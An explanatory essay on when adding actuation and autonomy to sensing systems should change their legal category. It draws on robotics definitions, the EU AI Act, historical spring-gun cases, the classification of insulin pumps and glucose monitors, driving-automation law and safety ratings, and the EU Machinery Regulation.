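# When adding actuation and autonomy to a sensing system should change its legal category

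## What do sensing, acting and autonomy mean in law?

A sensing system collects or interprets information about its surroundings without changing them. Security cameras, heart-rate monitors and software that sorts incoming email are examples. Actuation is a system's ability to change something outside itself. Engineers can add it to any of these examples by connecting them to a motor, a drone, a door lock or a payment account. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each step.

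The law sorts systems into categories, which determine the duties, checks and liabilities that apply. A system does not necessarily change category when it starts to act, because a law can instead base its duties on what the system is for, how dangerous it is, or what it does to a person. A system that only senses may therefore carry far heavier duties than one that acts.

### The sense, decide, act loop

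Roboticists usually describe a robot as a loop. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, calls it See-Think-Act. Cameras, laser scanners and other sensors collect raw data, which software turns into descriptions of nearby objects. The robot combines these descriptions over time to estimate where it is and what surrounds it, then selects a behaviour. Planning software turns that behaviour into a feasible motion, and controllers drive the motors while correcting for error. The motion changes what the sensors detect next, and the loop repeats.

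In real machines, sensing, deciding and acting can run at different rates and may not be done by separate parts. In the textbook's example of a four-rotor drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, the planner runs at about 10 times a second and the flight controller at around 200. Gammelli and colleagues recommend picturing such a system as a graph of components that pass information to one another. Some newer systems learn a direct mapping from sensor input to action, and an inspector may find no separate component in them that decides. These systems still sense, decide and act, so a legal rule can refer to those functions with some confidence, but it would be unwise to refer to the parts that perform them.

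In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, the American law professor Ryan Calo (2015) used the loop to distinguish robots from similar devices. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act on the world. A remote-control car with a camera senses and acts, but the person holding the controls does the processing. A robot does all three, each to some degree.

This definition needs a test for acting, and Calo's working test is whether the system directly changes its environment. Presenting information in a form people can understand is not enough. Calo admitted that the boundary is unclear, because flashing lights on a screen can physically affect people by triggering epileptic seizures. Calo also imagined a room with a projected human figure that talks to visitors, has a line of credit and can order takeout food. Although nothing mechanical moves, Calo thought it would take "a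 somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that the system acts.

### Acting without autonomy, and autonomy without acting

*Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that remote pilots can deploy drones carrying sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel at Deltona High School in Florida. These drones can strongly affect a person, but a human decides when they do. An acoustic gunshot detector can be nearly the reverse. *Gunshot Detection*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes microphones that detect, record and locate gunfire and then alert the police. If no human reviews the alert before it goes out, the software classifies each sound without anyone's approval, but the detector does not physically change anything in the street.

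The same separation holds for AI agents, which are AI systems that take in information and act, often in several steps, to reach a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's "agency", which depends on the tools it can use, from its autonomy, which depends on how involved the user stays. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy. Another agent has many tools but stops to ask the user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy. On this view, autonomy is a design decision, and developers can run the same agent with the same tools at any of the paper's five proposed levels.

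"Autonomy" tends to mean different things in robotics and in law. Roboticists reserve the word for systems that choose among courses of action in situations nobody fully specified. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an industrial arm that has little autonomy in this sense because it follows a predetermined welding path. The arm may use sophisticated feedback to stay precise, but its designers settled the task, the sequence and nearly all the responses in advance. Legal definitions tend to emphasise independence from people. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, refers to "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". No person approves each weld, so if autonomy means only the absence of human approval, the welding arm is highly autonomous, and so is an automatic door. A law that made autonomy in this sense its only trigger would cover a great deal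 of simple automation.

There is also a dispute about whether autonomy comes in degrees. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises the AI Act and several other frameworks for treating it as a spectrum. It objects that this puts a heavily prompted chatbot and an agent that operates other software on the same scale, separated only by how much a human is present. The objection is fair, but it does not show that autonomy is all or nothing. The chatbot and the agent differ mainly in actuation, meaning what each can change. A second scale for actuation would meet the objection while keeping the scale for autonomy.

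Even a classification meant to separate the two scales can mix them. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) proposes to classify robots and agents on four dimensions: cyber, physical, social and thinking. It puts autonomous decision-making in the cyber dimension and "cognitive autonomy" in the thinking dimension, but it also gives a high physical score to systems that engage with the physical environment "with significant autonomy". The Deltona drones are hard to score on the physical dimension because they can spray a person in the face, but a human pilot flies them.

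### Physical and digital acts, and acts that can be undone

Actuation can be digital as well as physical. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists modifying "external state" among the defining features of agents, for example by sending emails, writing files, executing transactions or changing databases. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* likewise describes agents as executing actions that may affect their environment, such as issuing function calls. A function call is an instruction from an AI model to another piece of software. Some function calls change nothing, though, because they only fetch information such as a weather forecast. It therefore makes more sense to decide whether a digital act counts as actuation by its effect than by its technical form. Nannini and colleagues mention a draft European cybersecurity standard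 that applies this distinction to an email assistant, which needs permission to read messages but does not need permission to send or delete them.

Acts also differ in whether anyone can undo them. A shop can usually refund a mistaken charge, but nobody can recall an email once the recipient has read it. Locking a door for one minute may do lasting harm if someone needs to leave during that minute. Whether an act is physical or digital does not determine whether it is reversible. A motor can return a camera to its old position, but a deleted archive without a backup is gone.

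Article 7 of the EU AI Act already treats these as separate considerations. It lists factors that the European Commission must weigh before adding a use to the list of high-risk AI systems, which are the permitted systems that face the Act's strictest requirements. One factor is how autonomously a system acts and whether a human can override it. Others are the potential extent of the harm and whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". An outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. These factors guide the Commission when it revises the list, but they do not move an individual system from one category to another.

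### A microphone and a camera in a public square

The distinctions are easier to follow on a single case. Suppose that a city installs microphones and cameras in a public square, and that the system could take any of five forms:

- Version 1 records sound and video.
- Version 2 detects a gunshot and alerts an operator.
- Version 3 detects a gunshot and proposes to launch a drone, which takes off only if an operator approves.
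- Version 4 launches the drone itself.
- Version 5 launches the drone itself and also locks doors or blocks a person's path.

Version 4 performs the same physical act as version 3, but without approval. Version 5 also acts without approval, but unlike version 4 it affects people's freedom to move. A law based on autonomy should treat the step from version 3 to version 4 as important, while a law based on effects on people should give more weight to the step from version 4 to version 5. The five versions do not cover every combination of autonomy and effect. For example, a pilot-flown drone with pepper gel, like those at Deltona, has less autonomy than version 4 but does more to a person.

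Parts of the sequence already exist. Commercial gunshot detectors correspond to version 2. The police in Gwinnett County, Georgia, use hardware similar to that in version 3. 95.5 WSB's *Gwinnett County Police Department launches drone first responder program* (2026) describes drones that lift off remotely from automated docking stations at two precincts after certain emergency calls. A call for help starts the process there, whereas a microphone would start it in the square. Lipton's *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (2026) reported that hundreds of American police departments had cleared a regulatory hurdle to programmes of this kind. The full article, on Techdirt's *drone as first responder* page, describes a move partway from version 3 to version 4, in which drones flown by hand give way to drones that largely fly themselves, so that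 one operator can run several at once.

### What a legal category changes, and what can trigger it

A product's legal category can change what checks it needs before it goes on sale. The manufacturer of a kitchen scale can do its own checks, but a riskier device may need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product against the legal requirements.

It can also determine whether anyone may use the product at all. In the United States a drone pilot must normally keep the aircraft in sight, and flights beyond that range need further approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The restriction exists because the drone could collide with other aircraft, regardless of what its camera films. By February 2026, according to the Techdirt article, more than 1,000 public safety agencies had obtained the waivers that an automated programme needs. The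 FAA had streamlined the process in April 2025, and over the next ten months it granted more waivers than in the previous seven years combined.

Other duties begin when the product enters service or shortly before. California's AB 481 requires police departments to give notice and adopt policies before they acquire drones, and to publish yearly updates on their use. A legal category can also determine who pays when something goes wrong, the part of the law that most concerned Calo.

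A trigger is the fact that moves a system from one legal category to another, and legislators have several kinds to choose from. The AI Act relies heavily on intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider (roughly, whoever develops and markets the system) specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Nannini and colleagues show that intended purpose can put two technically similar agents in different categories. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes faces only transparency duties, although both may run on the same language model and call tools in the same way. The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the provider's own description, and a company that sells a general-purpose agent platform may not know what its customers will do with it.

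A law can instead classify systems by hazard. Under the AI Act, some systems are high-risk because they are safety components, meaning parts that prevent danger or create it when they fail. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, limits the term to AI systems that could adversely affect the health and safety of persons or property. A sensor with no moving parts can meet that description if people rely on it to stay safe.

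In data protection law, the rules on solely automated decisions are an example of a trigger based on the effect on a person. These are decisions that a system makes about someone without meaningful human involvement. Rejecting a loan application, for instance, can alter the course of someone's life even though it moves nothing physical. Intrusion can occur without any decision at all. Lipton points out that a police drone can film back gardens, rooftops and the inside of rooms from so far away that the people below have no idea it is there. The intrusion is complete before anyone acts on the footage.

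The last kind of trigger is a capability threshold, which depends on what a system can do, whatever its stated purpose. The European Commission notes that a general-purpose AI model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in whether the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk, which brings additional duties. Such a threshold could make the ability to act the trigger in its own right. But the Commission's example concerns the underlying model, not the camera or drone that somebody later connects to it.

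### Why robots trouble the law

Calo's 2015 article is a natural starting point for the view that acting, especially physical acting, deserves separate treatment. It begins with the history of US internet law. When software was new and full of faults, the courts quickly limited liability for it. They relied on the economic loss doctrine, which restricts claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for purely financial loss, so a customer whose computer destroyed valuable data often recovered nothing. Congress went further in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Calo sees these rules as a trade-off that gave the industry room to experiment and was acceptable because only information was at stake.

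Robots run on the same sort of code as other software, with many authors and behaviour that is difficult to predict, but they can physically injure people. The economic loss doctrine does not bar claims for physical injury, and the free speech arguments behind Section 230 have little force when a machine runs someone over. Calo concluded that the compromises of the internet era "will plausibly unwind". The line between informing and acting was already blurring in cars in 2015, when some lane-keeping systems only warned the driver and others made the steering wheel resist.

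Calo considered three qualities essential to robotics: physical embodiment, emergence and social valence. Calo used "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that nobody predicted, and preferred it to "autonomy" because that word suggests that the machine has intentions. Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive. For example, soldiers have put themselves at risk to save military robots.

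Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, admired the article but rejected its central premise. In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he denied that a technology has essential qualities to which the law responds. He argued that physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges and legislators had earlier chosen to limit liability for the other kinds of harm that software causes. Had they chosen differently, a robot's body would seem much less remarkable. Balkin observed that self-learning programs can lock gates, adjust the heating and trade securities, and that a program that destabilises a securities market may do catastrophic damage without touching anyone. He saw the deeper source of harm in a system being programmable and interacting with its surroundings, whether or not it has a body.

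This seems right but incomplete, and Calo concedes much of it with his example of the room that orders dinner. Physical injury will still make a large difference in a court that applies existing American doctrine. But a legislator deciding where new duties should begin cannot justify the line by pointing to that doctrine, because the lenient treatment of software was itself a policy choice, made to protect a young industry. The better argument for treating physical acts separately is that broken bones and deaths are hard or impossible to undo. That argument also applies well beyond robots, since Article 7 of the AI Act bars treating harm to health or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

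## Which devices already change category when they start to act?

Courts and legislators have already had to decide whether traps, insulin pumps and cars change legal category when they start to act. Each began as, or was closely related to, a device that only warned or measured. The law changed for all three, though for different reasons.

### Spring guns and alarm wires

A spring gun is a gun, often a shotgun, rigged to fire when someone disturbs a wire. After the Napoleonic Wars, hunger drove many people in England to poach, and landowners set spring guns and steel man-traps against them. An alarm gun used the same kind of wire to make a noise. The Museum of English Rural Life in Reading has one that disturbed poachers and warned of anyone who set it off. Both devices detect a person in the same way and differ only in what the wire sets off.

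English law at first tolerated spring guns too, as long as the landowner gave notice. In Ilott v Wilkes (1820), a man gathering nuts trod on a wire in a wood where he knew there were nine or ten spring guns. The judges accepted that the owner could not lawfully have shot him in person, but held that someone who enters with full knowledge of the guns fires the gun himself.

Parliament rejected this result in the Spring Guns Act of 1827. *Bird v Holbrook*, decided a year later, concerned a gun set before the Act. A tulip grower who had lost flowers and roots worth more than £20 to thieves had set the gun in a walled garden, with wires strung about fifteen inches from the ground. The plaintiff, unaware of the gun, went in to fetch a stray peafowl and was wounded. He won the case. Mr Justice Burrough observed that the grower could not even have taken him into custody, and that "no man can do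 indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly".

That maxim explains why the alarm wire was lawful and the gun wire was not. An owner standing in the garden could shout at a trespasser but not shoot him, so he could leave a wire that made a noise but not one that fired a gun. On this reasoning, the owner's own rights determine what the machine may do, and its ability to act makes no difference in itself.

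The 1827 ban survives as section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861*, which makes it a crime to set a spring gun, man-trap or "other engine" calculated to kill or inflict grievous bodily harm, with intent that it may do so to a trespasser or anyone else who comes into contact with it. The offence requires both the hazard and the setter's intent, and an ordinary alarm wire meets neither condition. The MERL museum's exhibition page *On the Hunt Case 1* calls alarm guns "now illegal" but cites no law, and the dealer Henry Krank openly sells adults the *Alarm Mine*, a trip-wire device that fires a blank. Section 31 exempts the usual traps for vermin and devices that protect a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise, so whether setting a spring gun in a house falls under this offence can depend on the time of day.

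The Court of Appeal's *Cockburn, R v* (2008) shows that a statute that describes a device by its mechanism can cover a passive object yet exclude one that acts on its victim. Nigel Cockburn had hung a steel object with some twenty protruding nails from the roof of a shed, so that it swung down at anyone who opened the door. It punctured an army officer's forearm. Cockburn's lawyers argued that the object was not an "engine" because gravity alone drove it. They relied on a 1964 case in which a man had wired a window to give his wife a severe electric shock, but escaped section 31 because loose electric wires were not a mechanical contrivance. The court upheld Cockburn's conviction and added that a deep hole with potentially lethal spikes would count as a man-trap, even though such a hole neither senses nor acts.

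American courts reached a similar position without a statute. In Katko v Briney (1971), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Intentional Torts*, an Iowa couple had suffered ten years of break-ins at an unoccupied farmhouse. After boarding up the windows and posting signs, they wired a 20-gauge shotgun to a bedroom door, aimed at the legs of anyone who opened it. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his shin bone. The jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa Supreme Court affirmed. It quoted the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which a landowner cannot do by a mechanical device what he could not do "immediately and in person". A sign warning of the gun would not have helped the Brineys, because an owner who is present does not gain the right to shoot a thief by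 warning him first.

Justice Larson dissented. He thought liability should depend on whether the Brineys meant to injure intruders or only to frighten them, and he wanted a properly instructed jury to decide. Iowa's legislature later took a different approach in criminal law. Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it an offence to set a spring gun, or a trap meant for a person to spring, that "can cause such person serious injury". This threshold depends on what the device can do, so meaning only to scare people is not obviously a defence.

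A second objection to spring guns concerns their autonomy. In *Johnson v. Patterson* (Connecticut, 1840), Judge Sherman had to decide whether a man could poison a neighbour's trespassing chickens after giving notice, and he used the case to attack *Ilott v Wilkes*. He reasoned that the shot is the owner's act, because the owner set the gun to shoot trespassers, while a trespasser who treads on the wire does not mean to be shot. He also objected that a spring gun kills "without the interposition of any intelligent being", and so kills a malicious poacher and a "poor insane wanderer" alike.

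Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, raised Katko v Briney as a precedent for security robots. A robot that reliably recognised a lost child would go some way towards answering Sherman, but it would not satisfy the rule in Katko, because the Brineys could not lawfully have shot even a correctly identified thief. Guard dogs also sense, choose and bite with nobody present, yet according to the notes in Open Casebook, some states allow owners to use them even at some risk to a trespasser's life, provided there is a warning. That exception is hard to reconcile with the rule for guns, and it would be a poor model for robots.

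### Glucose monitors and insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes must take insulin, and both too much and too little can kill. A continuous glucose monitor reads glucose through a sensor under the skin and displays the result. An insulin pump delivers insulin at a rate the user sets. A closed-loop system adds software that adjusts the pump according to the monitor's readings. Most are "hybrid", meaning users still tell the software about meals.

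The EU sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in ascending order of risk. The rules are in Annex VIII of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, and they follow intended purpose:

- Rule 10 puts devices that directly monitor vital physiological processes in class IIa, or in IIb if a change in the reading could mean immediate danger.
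- Rule 11 covers software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment. It starts at class IIa, but rises to IIb if a resulting decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Rule 12 puts devices that administer medicines in class IIa, or in IIb if they do so in a potentially hazardous way. An insulin pump fits the IIb description.
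- Rule 22 puts a treatment device in class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that "significantly determines the patient management by the device". It names closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples.

When several rules apply, the strictest prevails. A monitor and a pump that a patient operates separately can therefore both be in class IIb, while an integrated system that closes the loop between them is in class III. Rule 22 comes closer than most laws to making the sense-decide-act loop itself the trigger for a change of category. A chart by the certification body BSI marks the rule as new in the 2017 Regulation.

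However, the rule may not cover systems whose parts come from different companies. Annex VIII also provides that devices used in combination are classified separately, and that software that drives a device shares that device's class. If one company sells the sensor, another the pump and a third a phone app that links them, the diagnostic function is arguably not "integrated or incorporated" in the pump, although the patient receives the same treatment.

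Rule 11 also weakens any claim that a device's class depends on whether it acts. Under the rule's wording, software that only recommends an insulin dose is in class III if a bad recommendation could kill, the same class as a pump that delivers the dose without the patient's approval. The rule does not mention the patient's chance to reject the advice, though that chance may affect how likely a regulator thinks the harm is.

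The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses three classes, and its results are quite different. eCFR's *Continuous glucose monitor data management system* puts software that only organises past glucose readings, and recommends no treatment, in class I. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) puts live monitors that can pass readings to other devices in class II. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*, a consultancy's copy of the rule, lists calculators that recommend insulin doses in class II as well. In an order of December 2019, the FDA put the controllers that close the loop, which it calls "interoperable automated glycemic controllers", in the same class as these monitors and calculators.

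| What the system does | EU class, on the text of Annex VIII | US class |
|---|---|---|
| Organises past readings | Depends on its use in treatment | I |
| Reports live glucose | IIa or IIb | II |
| Recommends a dose | IIa, IIb or III | II |
| Adjusts insulin automatically | III if the loop is integrated | II |

In the United States, the "special controls" do change. These are the requirements that the FDA attaches to a particular type of device in class II. For dose calculators, they include labelling that identifies compatible insulins, describes the inputs and outputs, and explains how to avoid disruption when a user changes time zone. Controllers must also communicate reliably and securely with the pump. The FDA's *Product Classification* has a separate entry for controllers that can only suspend and resume insulin, although they fall under the same regulation.

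The divergence arises because the FDA places a device in class II when special controls are enough to give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, so a dangerous device can stay there if regulators know how to control the danger. Older continuous glucose monitors, for example, were in class III and needed full premarket approval, according to T1D Exchange, a diabetes research organisation, so a device that only measured glucose was once in a higher class than a device that doses insulin is now.

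In the US, too, the category applies to the product regardless of its mode. The FDA (2025) cleared the algorithm of the Omnipod 5, a tubeless insulin pump, as a class II controller in December 2025. Users can switch between an automated mode and a manual mode that disables the algorithm. The legal category stays the same when they switch, which is reasonable so long as the manufacturer had to show that the automated mode is safe. The EU classes may still change, since the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025) include Annex VIII among the parts of the Medical Device Regulation to be amended.

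### Is it safer to let the pump act?

Placing closed-loop systems in a higher class seems to rest on the assumption that acting adds risk. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested something close to this in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019). They randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71, 112 to a closed-loop system and 56 to a pump and a continuous monitor without the automatic link. Both groups had a sensor and a motor, so the main difference was whether software or the patient connected them.

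After six months, the closed-loop group's time in the target glucose range had risen from 61% to 71% of the day, while the other group's stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. Time spent with dangerously low glucose, which mattered more for safety because it is the harm an overactive pump would cause, was also lower with the closed loop, by 0.88 percentage points. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tubing that delivers the insulin failed, a failure that can happen with any pump.

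The trial was too small to measure rare disasters, and the participants knew which treatment they had. Still, it is good evidence that a device that acts can be safer than one that only measures. A device that only measures relies on a person who has to sleep, work and do arithmetic several times a day. Kudva and colleagues (2025) extended the result to type 2 diabetes in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*. Among 319 adults, glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood glucose, fell by 0.6 percentage points more over 13 weeks with automated delivery than in the comparison group. That group had glucose monitors but kept their usual way of taking insulin, mostly injection, so the trial tested the pump and the automation together.

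A sensor that only measures can also cause harm. In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors gave falsely low readings, and it linked the fault to 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide. People who trust a falsely low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin they need. A closed-loop system using the same reading would withhold the insulin automatically. The bad measurement can harm the patient in both cases, which is a strong reason to regulate the sensor heavily before anyone connects it to a pump.

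### Driver assistance and self-driving

In cars, unlike insulin pumps, the important legal change comes well after the machine has started to act. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its standard J3016. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary interventions such as emergency braking. A level 1 system steers or controls speed. A level 2 system does both continuously, but the driver must still watch the road and be ready to correct the system at any moment. A level 3 system does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person must take over when the system signals. A level 4 system can bring the car to a safe state without help.

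A level 2 car and a level 3 car can therefore have the same motors and follow the same path, but they differ in who must notice that something has gone wrong. This line is based on autonomy, and it is a demanding one because it depends on what the manufacturer allows the human to stop doing. As with intended purpose under the AI Act, the manufacturer's own label counts. If it sells a very capable system as level 2, the driver remains responsible for supervising it, even though people supervise badly when a machine rarely fails.

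SAE levels have no legal force of their own, and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use them. A vehicle satisfies the Act's self-driving test if it was designed or adapted with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Because the test requires both intended purpose and capability, a capable car does not become self-driving in law just because its owner stops monitoring it.

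A car that passes the test enters the new category only once the government authorises it. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the vehicle continues to satisfy the test. While the self-driving feature is engaged, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The immunity ends if the car issues a proper demand to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. A licensed operator must oversee journeys with no user-in-charge.

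A traffic offence becomes a regulatory matter for the company, which does not simply inherit the driver's criminal liability. The authorities can fine the company, order changes or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information, or giving false information, can be a crime. Compensation is separate. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and may then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Ministers planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

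Without such a statute, the division of responsibility is less clear. In August 2025, a Miami jury considered a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, had reached for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, even though, on a strict reading of the levels, the driver was in charge throughout.

### What happens to a safety rating when the driver goes

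Engineering standards quantify how well drivers can avoid harm. ISO 26262, the main international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, rates each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3, where S3 covers life-threatening and fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4, where E4 covers situations that make up more than about a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C1 means at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 means at least 90% could, and C3 means fewer than 90% could.

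Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The standard sets out the levels in a table, but when every rating is at least 1, adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

Consider a lane-keeping system that develops a fault on a motorway and steers slowly towards the next lane. A collision at that speed could kill, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so exposure is E4. Suppose that the steering motor is weak enough for nearly any driver with hands on the wheel to hold the car straight. Controllability is then C1:

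3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which gives level B.

Now the manufacturer tells the driver to read a book. The motor, the fault, the road and the possible crash are all the same, but hardly anyone will correct the steering in time, so controllability becomes C3:

3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which gives level D.

The hazard has moved up two levels, from B to D, although the car has gained no new ability to act. At level D, the ISO 26262 target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours, ten times stricter than at level B. Designers usually have to add a second steering channel or some other backup, because no person is there to take over. Lane assistance may also count as a safety component under the EU AI Act, but the ISO 26262 classification makes no reference to AI.

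The calculation is only as accurate as its estimate of what drivers can do. If supervisors at level 2 are inattentive, C1 overstates what they can do and the car needed a stricter rating. The standard also covers only malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from a system that is working properly but mistakes a white lorry for the sky.

### Crash records of driverless cars

The best evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that, through January 2025, Waymo's driverless cars had crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse 85% less often than human drivers in the same cities. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. Crashes that injured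 pedestrians were 92% less frequent. Waymo's own later figures, which cover 127 million miles through September 2025, put the reduction in serious crashes at about 90%.

These differences are large and would be hard to explain away entirely. But the researchers worked for Waymo, and human crash statistics need adjusting because many minor crashes go unreported. The cars drove in a handful of mostly sunny cities and did little motorway driving. They also haven't yet driven far enough to compare death rates. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles, so even a fleet no safer than average would be expected to have fewer than two deaths over that distance.

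The comparison also differs from the insulin trial, in which Brown and colleagues gave both groups a sensor and a pump and varied the link between them. Waymo's benchmark is ordinary city traffic, including old cars, drunk drivers and teenagers. The comparison supports letting these particular cars onto the road without a driver. But a regulator can't use it to determine how much of the benefit comes from removing the driver, since nobody has run the same cars over the same streets with an attentive human ready to intervene.

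## How does machinery law treat robots that sense, decide and move?

European Union law regulates road vehicles separately from most other machines. Warehouse robots, robot arms and circular saws will come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027. A 2006 directive remains in force until then, and dealers may keep selling machines afterwards if they lawfully reached the market under it.

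The date has held despite some pressure for delay. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four manufacturers' associations asked the European Commission to postpone the provisions on machine learning by at least 24 months, and those on cybersecurity until December 2027. The European trade union confederation, ETUC, replied that machines that rely on AI for safety are rightly on the high-risk list and need an independent check. By March 2026 the associations had dropped their request on machine learning, without giving reasons. The European Commission's draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) show that in April it foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity provisions either. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that the recent changes to the AI Act's timetable do not affect the date.

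### What counts as a machine

Under the Regulation, machinery is an assembly of linked parts, joined "for a specific application", with at least one moving part and a drive system other than direct human or animal effort. A robot arm meets this definition and a fixed camera does not, so physical actuation is close to a requirement. Autonomy is not required, since a bench saw qualifies as well as a walking robot.

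Once a product is covered, though, whether it moves has little effect on how the law treats it. Each safety requirement applies only if the machine presents the corresponding hazard, so the manufacturer of a slow, light robot may have much less to do than the manufacturer of a metal press. The Regulation also excludes some products because of their purpose, including weapons, machines specially designed for the police or the military, and household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner with a wireless connection senses, decides and moves, but the Regulation probably doesn't cover it if it is for home use. One of the Regulation's lists of dangerous machines includes hand-fed woodworking planers, even though they sense nothing.

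Software can be a product in its own right if it is a safety component. For this, it must have a safety function, a company must sell it independently, its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to run without it. Take a program that recognises people in camera images and stops a forklift before it hits them. A company that sells this program to forklift makers is a manufacturer under the Regulation, with its own conformity assessment to complete. A route-planning program that drives the same forklift around the warehouse would not normally be a product in itself, although it causes far more movement. What counts is the harm that people rely on the software to prevent. (The AI Act also uses the term "safety component", but with its own test.)

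### Which robots need an outside check

Annex I of the Regulation contains two lists of riskier products. A notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government, must assess any product in Part A. The European Commission told its expert group that manufacturers of Part B products may declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards (technical standards the EU has officially recognised) that cover all the relevant requirements. Products on neither list need no outside check.

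Two entries in Part A concern AI. One is for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other is for machines with such a safety system built in, but in that case the notified body assesses only the safety system and not the rest of the machine. The effect is easiest to see on a factory robot arm that is not otherwise on either list:

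| Part of the robot | Place in Annex I | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software that moves the arm and has no safety function | None | The manufacturer |
| Conventional scanner, sold separately, that detects people near the arm | Part B | The manufacturer if standards cover it fully, otherwise a notified body |
| Self-evolving software that detects people and stops the arm | Part A | A notified body |

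Machinery law is least strict about the software that moves a robot arm, which can make it hit someone, and most strict about the software that detects people nearby. This makes sense because people can stand near the arm only if the detector is reliable, and if it fails, there may be nothing else to stop the arm from hitting them. Glucose sensors deserve strict rules for the same reason.

The Commission can add products to the lists or remove them. It must weigh the nature of the hazard, the severity and reversibility of the harm, the number of people at risk, how often they are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. For safety components, it must also consider the likely consequences of a failure. These criteria resemble the severity, exposure and controllability scales that engineers use for cars, and they do not include movement or autonomy. A product with a serious inherent risk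 goes into Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or the methods for assessing a new technology are uncertain. The AI entries could therefore move to Part B as standards mature.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is a more immediate problem. Many neural networks learn before sale and then stay fixed. On a narrow reading, a fixed network does not evolve, so a manufacturer could avoid the notified body's check by freezing it. On a wide reading, any safety function learned from data counts. According to IBF Solutions, the manufacturers' associations complained that the question was unsettled. The Commission's guide to the Regulation was still in draft in April 2026. The wide reading serves the purpose of the check better, because a frozen detector can still miss a person in a posture that was rare in its training data. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving",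 and a court might not accept it.

### What the Regulation requires of autonomous machines

Some duties apply only to machines whose behaviour evolves and that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not let such a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". It must allow data on the safety software's decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must ensure that this data is kept for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

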